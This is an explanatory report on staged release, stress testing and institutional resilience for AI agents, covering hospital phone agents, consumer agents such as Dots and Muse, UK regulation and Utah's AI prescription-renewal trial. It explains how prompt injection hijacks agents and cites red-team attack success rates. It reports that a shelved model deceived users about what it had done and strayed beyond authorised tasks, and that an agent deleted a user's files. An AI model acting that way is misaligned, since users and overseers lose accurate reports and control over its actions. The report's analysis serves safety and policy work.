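# Staged Release and Resilience Testing for AI Agents in Human Institutions

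## What staged release, stress testing and resilience mean for AI agents

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, accounts or machines, with limited human direction. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) notes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on a definition. Hospitals, companies and government offices now give agents work that staff used to do, such as answering phones, changing records and writing code. Many use *staged release*, introducing a system in steps, each adding users, tasks, permissions or independence. Before and between steps, they can test the agent under bad conditions and alongside other agents. They can also assess whether the institution would cope if the agent failed.

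### One agent on a hospital phone line

Temple Health, a hospital system in Philadelphia, put an agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, on its phone lines in June 2026. At first the agent only verified callers' identities, and within weeks it was doing this on thousands of calls a week. Kayser (2026) reports in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* that by November Temple was extending it to prescription requests, password resets and general questions.

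AWS tells hospitals to start narrow, set measurable goals and then expand. Each expansion passes a *gate*, which is the condition a release must meet before it moves to its next stage, together with the person or body that decides whether it has met it. Kayser's report gives Temple's call volume but no error rate, and volume alone would make a weak gate, since an agent can handle many calls quickly and still approve the wrong callers. Some releases fail at a gate, as when Nebraska Medicine ended a pilot of an AI tool for its cancer registry after accuracy topped out near 80 percent (Bruce, *The pilot we killed*, 2026). A hospital that finds a problem after a release has passed its gate needs *rollback*, which means returning to an earlier stage or switching the system off, and undoing its effects where possible. Temple could, for instance, stop the agent from handling prescriptions but let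 it keep checking callers' identities.

A hospital can learn a lot about an agent before it speaks to any patient. In a *test environment*, a technical setting meant to keep an agent's actions away from real people and systems, the agent can handle invented callers and use a copy of the records. In *shadow mode*, the agent runs on real cases, and the hospital records its outputs without acting on them. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the new version receives the same live inputs as the old one and engineers measure how far the two diverge. Shadow mode is limited for a phone agent because the caller responds to the clerk and never hears what the agent would have said.

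A *regulatory sandbox* is a legal arrangement that relaxes or adapts rules for a supervised trial, such as Utah's three-phase trial of AI prescription renewals.

A *stress test* puts the agent under loads, faults or conditions worse than those of normal operation, such as twice the usual Monday calls while the records system keeps timing out. An *interaction test* examines how several agents, or agents and people, behave together. Suppose a patient's AI assistant phones for a refill, the hospital's agent passes the request on, and a pharmacy's agent queries it. The three may order the drug twice even if each works well alone.

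The remaining terms concern the hospital more than the agent. *Resilience* is an institution's capacity to keep its essential work going through a failure, to recover and to adapt. A *resilience baseline* is a measurement of that capacity taken before the agent arrives, such as how many callers the clerks can verify by hand in an hour. The hospital compares later measurements with it. *Fallback capacity* is how much of the work people or other systems can do when the agent is unavailable. *Impact tolerance* is the longest or largest disruption to an important service that an institution has decided to accept. For example, a hospital might decide that no urgent caller should wait more than ten minutes. In a *common-cause failure*, many units fail at once because they share a model, supplier or condition. If dozens of hospitals rent the same phone agent, one faulty update could block all their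 lines on the same morning.

### Why release in stages

In AI, the term "staged release" goes back to GPT-2, a language model that writes coherent paragraphs of text but takes no actions. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 and at first published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November. OpenAI worried about fake news articles, impersonation in email and automated abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gave three reasons for the nine-month delay. The delay allowed time to analyse risks between releases, let findings from the smaller models inform decisions about the larger ones, and gave researchers and the public time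 to adapt.

The same reasoning applies to agents. A hospital knows least about an agent on the day it starts, so it should begin where the fewest people are exposed to the least harm. Each stage then provides evidence for the next. Meanwhile, clerks learn which calls the agent hands over badly, and patients learn how to reach a person.

The value of test evidence depends on the rule for deciding whether to release. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a rule for agents that rewrite their own prompts or tools, and it would suit many other releases. The organisation sets its pass marks before it sees any results, then tests on fresh cases. The new version must improve at least one main objective by a margin δ, and no protected ability may fall by more than a margin ε. Certain requirements, such as limits on data access, must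 be met whatever the score. In the phone example, δ might be thirty seconds off the average call and ε a tenth of a percentage point more misidentified callers. Lonkar has not tried the rule on a working agent. The rule is valuable because it prevents an organisation from choosing the standard after seeing the pilot's results.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, suggested that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets early access to a model, partly because auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results.

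It is hard to say whether GPT-2's staged release achieved much. OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse, but it mostly monitored public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that states or skilled criminals could have escaped notice. Even if misuse was low, that would not prove that the delay prevented any. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records debate over the decision and continuing support for staged release.

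### Model size and permission

OpenAI used size as a stand-in for capability, since larger versions wrote coherent text more reliably. Each release was final, because once people had downloaded a model, OpenAI could not take it back or restrict how they used it. The company did not control the pace either. Students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University independently replicated GPT-2 during 2019, and the Brown group published its version. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the model itself later, but the model leaked after 12 days.

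When an agent runs on its operator's systems, however, the operator can change what the agent may do without changing the model. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer, ExxonMobil, does this. Reviewers rate what an agent is technically able to do on a five-level scale, and that rating sets only the maximum autonomy it may be given. They then choose a permitted level based on the possible impact, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and who is accountable for them. The company can raise or lower that level later while keeping the same model, and it chose to keep one highly capable data engineering agent below its maximum. Similarly, an employee may be able to approve a payment and still need a signature. The approach depends on the limits holding in practice, which is a technical question that a written permission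 does not settle.

### Five things to widen

Staging by permission leaves open what exactly each stage widens. There are at least five candidates.

The number of users is the easiest to see. The Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is expanding a voice agent from a pilot to all eight of its sites, after the share of calls going directly to triage nurses, who judge how urgent a case is, fell by nearly two-thirds (Hughes, 2026, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*). That drop eases the load on nurses, but it does not by itself establish that callers who needed a nurse reached one. Temple is instead widening the range of tasks.

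An agent's permissions determine which systems it can reach and whether it can change them or only read them. In 2025, GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, limited both who could use its first coding assistants and what they could do with them. IMDA reports that only GovTech employees could use the assistants, and that they could not connect them to external tool servers or use them on critical infrastructure.

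Agents differ in how independent they are of human approval. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common patterns: a person approves each consequential action beforehand, a person reviews the results afterwards, or the agent runs freely until a risk signal makes it stop and ask. Temple's phone agent resembles the third, since AWS says that urgent calls, frustrated callers and requests for a human go to staff. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by the user's role, from operator to observer. An observer has only activity logs and an emergency off switch. An agent is more independent than its settings indicate if its user has stopped paying attention and approves everything, and the paper also raises the question of how to prevent such meaningless approvals.

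Operators can easily forget about the number of interacting agents, because it can grow without any decision on their part as suppliers and customers adopt their own agents. IMDA warns that poor coordination between agents may appear only over time and under realistic conditions.

Two invented releases show how far apart these can lie.

| What widens | Hospital phone line | Small clinic's billing office |
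|---|---|---|
| Users | Every caller at eight sites | Three clerks |
| Tasks | Confirming identity | Claims, refunds and disputes |
| Permissions | Reads names and birth dates | Changes accounts and sends payments |
| Independence | Hands over to staff at any doubt | Acts alone; a clerk reads the log on Fridays |
| Interacting agents | One | Several, including insurers' agents |

A fault on the phone line would reach thousands of people and delay most of them by a few minutes, while a fault in the billing office would reach few people but could move a lot of money, so neither release is simply the larger one. If an organisation widens several of the five at once, it also cannot tell which change caused a new kind of failure.

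### Rollout and rollback in ordinary software

Software engineers have a routine for much of this. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's engineering guidance, defines canarying as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating it. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency asks government bodies to take a similar approach with AI systems by shifting traffic between the old and new versions, checking that the new one is healthy before sending it requests, and returning automatically to the last stable version after any critical failure they have defined in advance. A person decides what to do about other failures. *Governed Capability Evolution* also treats demotion to shadow mode and restriction to lower-risk settings as forms of rollback. Lonkar points out that rollback cannot undo an agent's irreversible actions in the outside world. A hospital might restore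 last week's version of its phone agent in minutes, but a prescription refill that went to the wrong patient would remain with that patient until somebody found the mistake.

### What staging assumes

Staging therefore works only under three conditions. First, early failures have to resemble later ones, so that results from a summer of identity checks help predict how the agent will handle prescription requests in winter. Second, somebody has to notice the failures before the next stage begins. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, observe that an agent can fail silently, and that a wrong decision at step 7 of a long task may become visible only at step 50. They advise organisations to record every step and not just the final output. Third, people have to be able to undo the damage. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent whose changes an engineer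 can reverse, because they are saved in a version-controlled repository, with an agent that sends commands to an industrial chemical process. These conditions do not always hold, as the section "What a small trial cannot show" explains, and when they fail the harm depends largely on how well the institution copes.

### Reliability, robustness and resilience

An agent is reliable if it seldom fails and robust if it works in bad conditions. Resilience is the institution's ability to cope when the agent fails. A hospital with a mediocre agent may be quite resilient if its clerks are well drilled in the manual procedure, but even an excellent agent won't make it resilient if nobody remembers that procedure.

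An average success rate is a poor guide to reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency by running each task several times and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed. The score is 1 if every task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80 percent of attempts. The first always completes four-fifths of the tasks and always fails the rest, so it scores 1, and a hospital that learns which tasks it fails can send them to staff. The second succeeds four times in five on every task and scores 0.36. Its failures can't be avoided this way because every task is equally likely to fail. The paper measures robustness by dividing accuracy under deliberate faults by normal accuracy, so an agent that drops from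 90 percent to 72 percent when its tools time out scores 0.8.

In tests of 15 models on two sets of tasks, reliability improved only slightly over two years of rising accuracy. Stronger models have appeared since, and the gap may have narrowed, but accuracy and reliability would still be different things.

Sources use these terms differently. Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness as one part of reliability. For Huo and colleagues, resilience testing means checking whether an agent survives tool timeouts and unreachable services, which this report calls robustness. (They also cite evidence that only 7 to 8 percent of tests in open-source agent projects address security, performance, resilience and similar qualities, and that most of those concern security.) *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises the European Union's AI Act for framing robustness mainly as resilience to technical faults,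 with redundancy and fail-safe mechanisms as the main remedies. So when a supplier promises a hospital a "resilient" agent, it may mean only that the agent can handle technical faults, not that the hospital could cope if the agent failed.

AWS told Kayser that its agent cuts about one minute from a four-minute call at UC San Diego Health, another AWS customer, freeing roughly 630 staff hours a week for other patient needs. That implies some 38,000 calls a week. If the agent stopped, the hospital would immediately have to replace those hours, the equivalent of nearly sixteen people working forty-hour weeks, or let callers wait. The hospital's fallback capacity is the share of those hours it could supply.

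That capacity can shrink while the agent performs well. IMDA warns that agents tend to take over the entry-level tasks that new staff learn from, so in time employees may no longer know how to carry out critical processes by hand. A hospital therefore has to measure the baseline before the agent starts running, because clerks measured a year later will have gone a year without practice.

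## Personal and browser agents released to one group of users at a time

A hospital can at least measure how well its clerks manage without an agent before giving one its phone line. A person who lets an agent into an email account has no clerks and probably no manual procedure, so they depend heavily on how carefully the developer released the agent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, not a regulator, set the release stages for three recent consumer agents, Claude for Chrome, Dots and Muse respectively. The companies chose who went first, what the agent could do and when other people could join. (The section "Rules for gradual deployment in the European Union, Singapore and the United States" covers statutory rules on trials.)

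### Claude for Chrome

In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its model, Claude, read and act on pages in Google's Chrome browser, for example by filling in forms, managing email or scheduling. Anthropic gave access to 1,000 subscribers to Max, one of its more expensive plans, and let others join a waiting list.

Anthropic was most concerned about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides a command in a website, email or document that the agent reads. The attack can work because a language model takes in its user's request and the material it is reading as one stream of text, and can mistake words in that material for instructions. If the agent follows the command, it may delete messages or pass on private data, using access that its user gave it for something else. Phishing works on people in much the same way, but a victim of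 prompt injection may not see the deceptive message or anything else unusual.

Anthropic tested the agent by attacking it. The attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 11.2 percent of the time with them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s new Claude extension runs in Google Chrome*. The safeguards included permissions, confirmation requests and classifiers, which are programs that flag suspicious content. They cut the success rate of browser-specific attacks from 35.7 percent to zero, according to AI News' *Anthropic Pilots Claude for Chrome with Safety Controls*.

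Overall, the safeguards stopped only about half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 11.2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 1 − 0.888¹⁰, or about 70 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent that resists one attack will probably resist a near copy of it. The zero is encouraging, but it covers only the attacks that Anthropic thought to test.

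Anthropic also limited the damage a successful attack could do. It blocked financial, adult and pirated-content sites by default, and Claude asked for permission before risky actions such as sharing personal data. So the pilot limited Claude's permissions and independence as well as the number of users. The block on financial sites may have protected people most, because it kept Claude from moving money on a bank's website even if Claude failed to recognise an attack.

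Anthropic later moved the extension from a research preview to a beta and opened it to every Max subscriber. It wrote that improvements in Claude's resistance to prompt injection had informed the decision. That ties the wider release to a safety measurement, as a gate should, but improvement is a weaker condition than a pass mark. Lonkar's rule would have required Anthropic to name, before testing, the success rate for prompt injection attacks at which it would not open the extension to more users.

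Some critics doubted that any such rate would be low enough. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Willison, 2025) repeated a prediction, made two days before the launch, that the whole idea of an agentic browser extension was "fatally flawed" and that nobody could build one safely, but it credited Anthropic for devoting most of its announcement to the risks. If the prediction is right, more stages will not bring the attack success rate to zero, and Anthropic has to decide which sites and actions it can allow at the current rate.

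### Dots

OpenAI launched Dots at its annual developer event on 29 September 2026. A dot is an agent inside ChatGPT that keeps working between conversations. It has its own cloud computer and can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts its user connects. Users define what it may do on its own. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts.

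Over the next nine weeks, OpenAI changed who could use Dots and which models they ran on. The dates below come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) and *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, and from Forlini's news report *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Adults on the Pro plans (from $100 a month) and Business Premium; Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's top model, ran every dot; large companies on the Enterprise plan got a beta, switched off by default |
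| 28 October | No new group | Some US Pro users could text their dot, and it could text them unprompted |
| November | No new group | OpenAI began sending some tasks to cheaper models, starting with GPT-6.1 Terra |
| 2 December | Subscribers to Plus ($20 a month) worldwide, and users in the regions that had waited | Dots became active by default for Enterprise customers |

The November change weakens the evidence from the first stage, because Pro users spent October finding faults in a dot that ran on GPT-6 Astra. A different model may bring back a fault that OpenAI had fixed or introduce new ones, and Plus subscribers would then be the first large group to encounter them. The change in the Enterprise default also matters, because by December a company had Dots even if its administrator had made no decision about them. In September the administrator had to allow them first.

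OpenAI also expanded access in several ways on the same day in December, so a rise in complaints in January could be due to less experienced users, unfamiliar European websites, or companies that never meant to switch the agents on.

### Is a subscription tier a safety stage?

OpenAI told reporters that its Pro subscribers were "power users" and eager early adopters, and that it had worked with them to make Dots more reliable and capable. Forlini notes that the company often launches features at higher tiers, as it did with its coding tool Codex in May 2025. Cost also shaped the timing. A month before the December launch, Adam Fry, who heads ChatGPT's consumer business, said that bringing Dots to most users would take a breakthrough in computing efficiency. At the launch, OpenAI said it had made one. Its new GPT-6.2 Sol model costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the more demanding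 everyday tasks. Forlini mentions no safety result that Dots had to achieve before OpenAI opened it to the $20 tier.

A high price makes the first release somewhat safer. It keeps the group small, and people who pay $100 a month for ChatGPT have probably used it enough to notice when it goes wrong. But that experience also makes them a poor guide to the next group. Someone who writes careful rules for a dot and reads its activity log will have fewer accidents than someone who connects everything on the first evening and approves whatever appears. A high price also doesn't limit the damage to any one person. A Pro subscriber who runs a business may connect its accounts and customer records, and would then have more to lose than most people on the cheaper plan.

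A release stage can be classified by what would have prevented the next one. For Dots, the condition Fry named publicly was the cost of computing. If that cost had stayed high, Plus subscribers would presumably still be waiting, however safe the agent was. The Pro stage was therefore mainly commercial, though OpenAI also learned something about reliability from it. Claude for Chrome began with something closer to a safety stage. Anthropic also sold it through an expensive plan, but at first admitted only 1,000 of the plan's subscribers, and cited attack tests when it later admitted the rest.

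### Muse

Meta's agent, Muse, is free to use, so Meta could not release it to paying users first. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), which Newsroom America reposted from the technology newsletter Platformer, reports that Meta plans to take a cut of transactions instead of charging for use. This gives the company a financial interest in people letting Muse buy things for them.

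Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026 only to people aged 18 and over in the United States, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy*. On 21 October, about six weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts. According to a Fortune headline (2026), demand led Zuckerberg to get the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits.

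The same failure rate produces far more successful attacks in a group ten thousand times the size of Anthropic's pilot. Suppose each user's agent reads 50 web pages a day and one page in 100,000 contains a hidden command (both figures are invented). With 1,000 users, an agent would read such a page once every two days on average. At the 11.2 percent rate that Anthropic measured in 2025, an attack would succeed about once every 18 days. With 10 million users and the same rate, about 560 attacks would succeed every day. Muse's rate may be far lower, but attackers have more reason to plant commands when millions of agents are reading.

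Meta relies heavily on containment. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each Muse runs on a dedicated cloud computer that has its own browser, holds the credentials for the services a person connects, and is closed to other people's agents. This should stop a fault in one person's agent from spreading directly to another's. It gives less protection against an agent that misuses its own user's accounts, because the agent needs those credentials to do its job. Meta also said at launch that support for Shop Pay, a payment service, and 1Password, a password manager, was coming. These would let Muse pay in more places and use people's existing logins.

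The other control is the user's choice of how much access to give Muse. Meta sets the first stage, and each person then in effect runs a private staged release, perhaps connecting a calendar first and adding email and payments later. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) named people's willingness to grant progressively more access as the thing to watch. Starting small is sensible, but someone deciding whether to connect a bank card has only a few weeks of personal experience to go on. Meta can judge much better whether the next step is safe because it can see patterns across millions of accounts.

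### A gate that held: GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day before it launched Dots, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its users and developer intend. Newsroom America reported that, among other problems, the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. The Wall Street Journal also reported that the model had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

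Deception of this kind would undermine a staged release, because a personal agent's user is usually the person best placed to notice its failures, and the user relies on the agent's own account of its work. If a dot falsely claimed to have cancelled a subscription, its owner might find out from a bank statement two months later, after OpenAI had opened the next tier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and colleagues took care to assure reporters that Dots would run on the older GPT-6 Astra, which the company considers much better aligned.

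The decision is fairly strong evidence that a developer can keep to its own release requirements under commercial pressure. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that Dots launched less than a day after the announcement, so OpenAI gave up a new top model just as it entered a market where Meta had a three-week lead. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company now contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and watches them closely during internal use, and adds protections against misuse and misalignment at public release. The company says stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

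Still, OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. Outsiders could not tell a model that barely passed from one that passed easily. The gate also applied to only one model, not the whole 6.1 series. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and Terra later handled some of Dots' tasks. Both may have done well in the same tests, but a user of Dots who remembers the reassurance about GPT-6 Astra would need to know that they did. That user would also need some confidence that the models behave the same way outside tests, a problem discussed in "What a small trial cannot show".

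The shelving also shows that OpenAI applied its strictest known check to the model, before any customer could use it. A model can pass that check and still cause trouble once it has access to someone's inbox, a payment method and permission to act overnight. The product grants those permissions, and OpenAI could have tested their effects with a check between the Pro and Plus releases.

### What the UK regulators expect

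Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), data protection regulator (ICO) and communications regulator (Ofcom) coordinate their work on technology through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October 2026 they published the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents. It says that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it", a line that KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026) repeats from a press report.

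The four regulators followed this with a letter to ministers on 16 November, which DRCF (2026) describes as setting out their expectations of firms that bring these products to market. In it, they also complained that although some firms had approached them early and constructively, engagement had not been "consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*).

KBY Technologies, an IT news site, summarises the duties from two published accounts of the letter. Before launch, a firm must meet its legal obligations, check whether it needs authorisation, assess the risks and put safeguards in place. The regulators named fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations or decisions as risks to address. Users must stay in control and understand the risks specific to agents. The agents must also not undermine the operational resilience of the systems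 they connect to, such as those of banks and phone companies. Banks and phone companies still have their own obligations to customers who act through an agent.

None of this requires firms to release in stages, and KBY Technologies reads the letter as announcing no new rule. A firm that lets in 1,000 people first has still launched, so a small pilot does not seem to postpone the duties. Firms are expected to assess changes to a product against the same requirements and to keep talking to regulators after launch, which is the closest the expectations come to a gate. If Dots had been on sale in Britain in November, for example, the move to cheaper models would have been a natural change to reassess.

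Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November, eight days after the letter. *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three of the regulators issued warnings within hours. Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, said that Meta had been told clearly before the launch that people must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. On the same day, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. A technology company cannot avoid the need for authorisation by calling itself a provider, according to *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026).

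British users got Muse eleven weeks after Americans did, and Dots nine weeks after. Meta and OpenAI may have had commercial or technical reasons for the delay as well as legal ones, but it still worked as a release stage. By the time the agents reached Britain, millions of people elsewhere had used them and the regulators had had time to say what they expected. But the regulators' remit leaves a gap. Loosemore points out that nobody senior in the UK government has published a position on agents that use public services on a citizen's behalf, where a mistake can be harder to put right than a bad purchase.

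### Learning through release

Developers' main argument for releasing imperfect agents is that they cannot find every fault in advance. When OpenAI previewed Operator, an earlier browser agent, it warned that the agent would make mistakes and that it struggled with tasks such as managing calendars. ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* reports that the company expected early feedback to be vital to improving accuracy, reliability and safety. Google and Microsoft also kept their agents in preview at the time. Anthropic likewise hoped that the 1,000 subscribers given early access would help it refine protections before a broader release.

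Much of this argument is right. The web has far more badly built booking forms than any test environment, and real people give vaguer instructions than testers do. If someone has to go first, 1,000 volunteers are a much better choice than 10 million. A preview also gives other people time to adapt, as OpenAI intended with GPT-2.

However, user feedback reveals only the failures that people notice. Users could see Operator struggle to rearrange a calendar and tell OpenAI, but someone whose agent quietly forwards an email to a stranger because of a prompt injection won't know to report it. A low number of complaints during a pilot is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe from prompt injection. Developers learn more by attacking their own agents and searching the logs, and they can do much of this before giving any users access.

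Early users can also be harmed by the failures that developers learn from. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, described on social media how an agent called OpenClaw deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email, an episode that Axios recalled when Muse launched. Yue chose to run the agent, but the people whose messages sit in a user's inbox did not. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* raised the question of what happens to the data of a user's family and employer when an earlier OpenAI agent reads email and calendars. A subscriber can accept a risk to their own data in exchange for a useful assistant, but they cannot accept it for a sister who once emailed them her medical results and has no feedback form for reporting problems.

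The case for learning through release is therefore strongest while an agent works on its user's own affairs and the user can undo what it does. The case weakens once the agent can send messages, spend money or disclose information. Developers can keep requiring approval for those actions even after widening the release in other ways. In one of OpenAI's examples from December, a dot detects that a television its owner bought has become $300 cheaper and starts a refund request only once the owner approves.

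Businesses that deal with these agents have started setting their own limits. Resy, a restaurant booking service, has said that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. According to press reports cited by KBY Technologies, Amazon has blocked shopping agents from its main site, Walmart admits them through its own gateway, and United Airlines has banned transactions by unauthorised bots. These companies do not control when OpenAI or Meta opens the next tier, but they can decide whether agents may use their services. A Resy user could lose their account for using an agent, even if it did exactly what they asked.

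## Utah's three-phase trial of AI prescription renewals

Since January 2026, an AI agent from the health technology company Doctronic has renewed existing prescriptions, mostly for chronic conditions, for patients in Utah. The law allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, so Doctronic had to negotiate the stages of the agent's release with the state government, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta could decide for themselves when to let more people use their agents.

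The trial runs in a regulatory sandbox. In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive particular state rules for a company while it gathers evidence on whether to change them permanently. The contract for this trial is the Office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed on 23 and 24 October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. It lasts 12 months from signing, and the Office can extend it once by up to 12 more. The state's licensing division promises not to take enforcement action over renewals that follow the agreed procedure, but patients keep their right to sue.

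In support of the trial, Doctronic argues that renewals take up doctors' time and that many people cannot easily reach a doctor. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets and faces a long wait for an appointment may stop taking them. Medical Economics (2026) reports that Doctronic charges $4 per renewal.

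### One renewal, from request to pharmacy

A woman who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has no refills left, for example, would first open a free account. Before discussing her request, the agent must tell her that it is an AI, how Doctronic will use her data and how she can complain to the state. An outside service then verifies her identity, which also stops people from opening several accounts to get extra medication.

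The patient photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug, dose and instructions and checks that the name on the label is hers. It also queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.

The agent then takes a medical history. It confirms what the drug is for, checks whether it still works, and asks about side effects, other medicines and supplements, allergies, recent illnesses, laboratory tests and symptoms. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines. If a renewal seems appropriate, it sends a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy she has chosen. In the first phase, a physician must approve the prescription before the agent sends it.

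The agent must escalate a case to a physician if it falls outside the guidelines, the information conflicts, or the patient's condition suggests a complication. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system. The patient's own doctor receives no alert. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic leaves patients to tell their doctors, though it sends its refill data to Surescripts, where a doctor's record system can retrieve it.

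The agent may not:

- start a new prescription or change a dose or treatment plan;
- renew controlled substances, such as opioids;
- renew injectable drugs or short courses of antibiotics;
- renew drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring;
- renew anything outside an agreed list, which began with 192 drugs.

Patients must also see a clinician, in person or by video, after a limited number of renewals. The list of eligible drugs includes antidepressants, statins, contraceptives, melatonin and vitamin E. The exclusion for laboratory monitoring is less strict than its wording suggests, since the state later proposed requiring recent test results for several drugs already on the list.

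### Three phases and the missing pass marks

In phase one, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the agent issues renewals itself and physicians review all of them afterwards. In phase three, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. This phase also includes a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

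Two press accounts differ from the signed agreement, which provides for review of 250 patients in total, across all drug classes, and then a full review of the next 1,000 in phase two. Medical Economics reports that physicians review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. The agreement sorts the drugs into nine classes, so physicians could review 2,250 renewals before they were issued. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample only 10 percent of cases in phase two, which would mean about 100 reviews if each patient made one request. If Doctronic and the state have since agreed to different terms, the change to phase two would matter most, because it would remove nine-tenths of the checks just as the agent starts to act alone.

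Schedule B of the agreement, which contains Doctronic's proposal, lists what each phase measures. Phase one measures how many requests the agent approves, how often physicians agree with it and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. Schedule B sets no threshold for any of these measurements. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before it moves to the next phase, and the Office can change or cancel the trial if the agent misses safety benchmarks. Officials therefore have to judge what is safe enough, and they can do so after seeing the results.

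Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, whose agent renews psychiatric prescriptions, does include pass marks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists them in a fact sheet comparing the two trials.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 192 common drugs at the start | Maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as SSRI antidepressants |
| Phase one | Review before issue, 250 patients | Review before issue, 250 requests |
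| Pass mark for phase one | None in the agreement | Physicians agree in more than 98% of cases |
| Phase two | Review after issue, 1,000 patients | Review after issue, 1,000 requests |
| Pass mark for phase two | None in the agreement | Physicians agree in more than 99% of cases |
| Phase three | Review of 5–10% each month | Random sample each month |

Legion's agent may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must hand the patient over to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. That could mean three eight-hour working days, far too long for someone who has just mentioned suicide.

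### What 250 reviews can establish

Suppose physicians review *n* independent renewals and find no errors. If the agent's true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper confidence bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

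Finding no errors in phase one's 250 cases would therefore rule out error rates above about 1.2 percent, and finding none in the 1,250 cases across both phases would rule out rates above about 0.24 percent. If Doctronic then renewed a hypothetical 100,000 prescriptions a year, an error rate of 0.24 percent would mean 240 wrong renewals a year. Most would probably do little harm, but a few might involve drugs such as blood thinners, where a mistake can cause serious harm.

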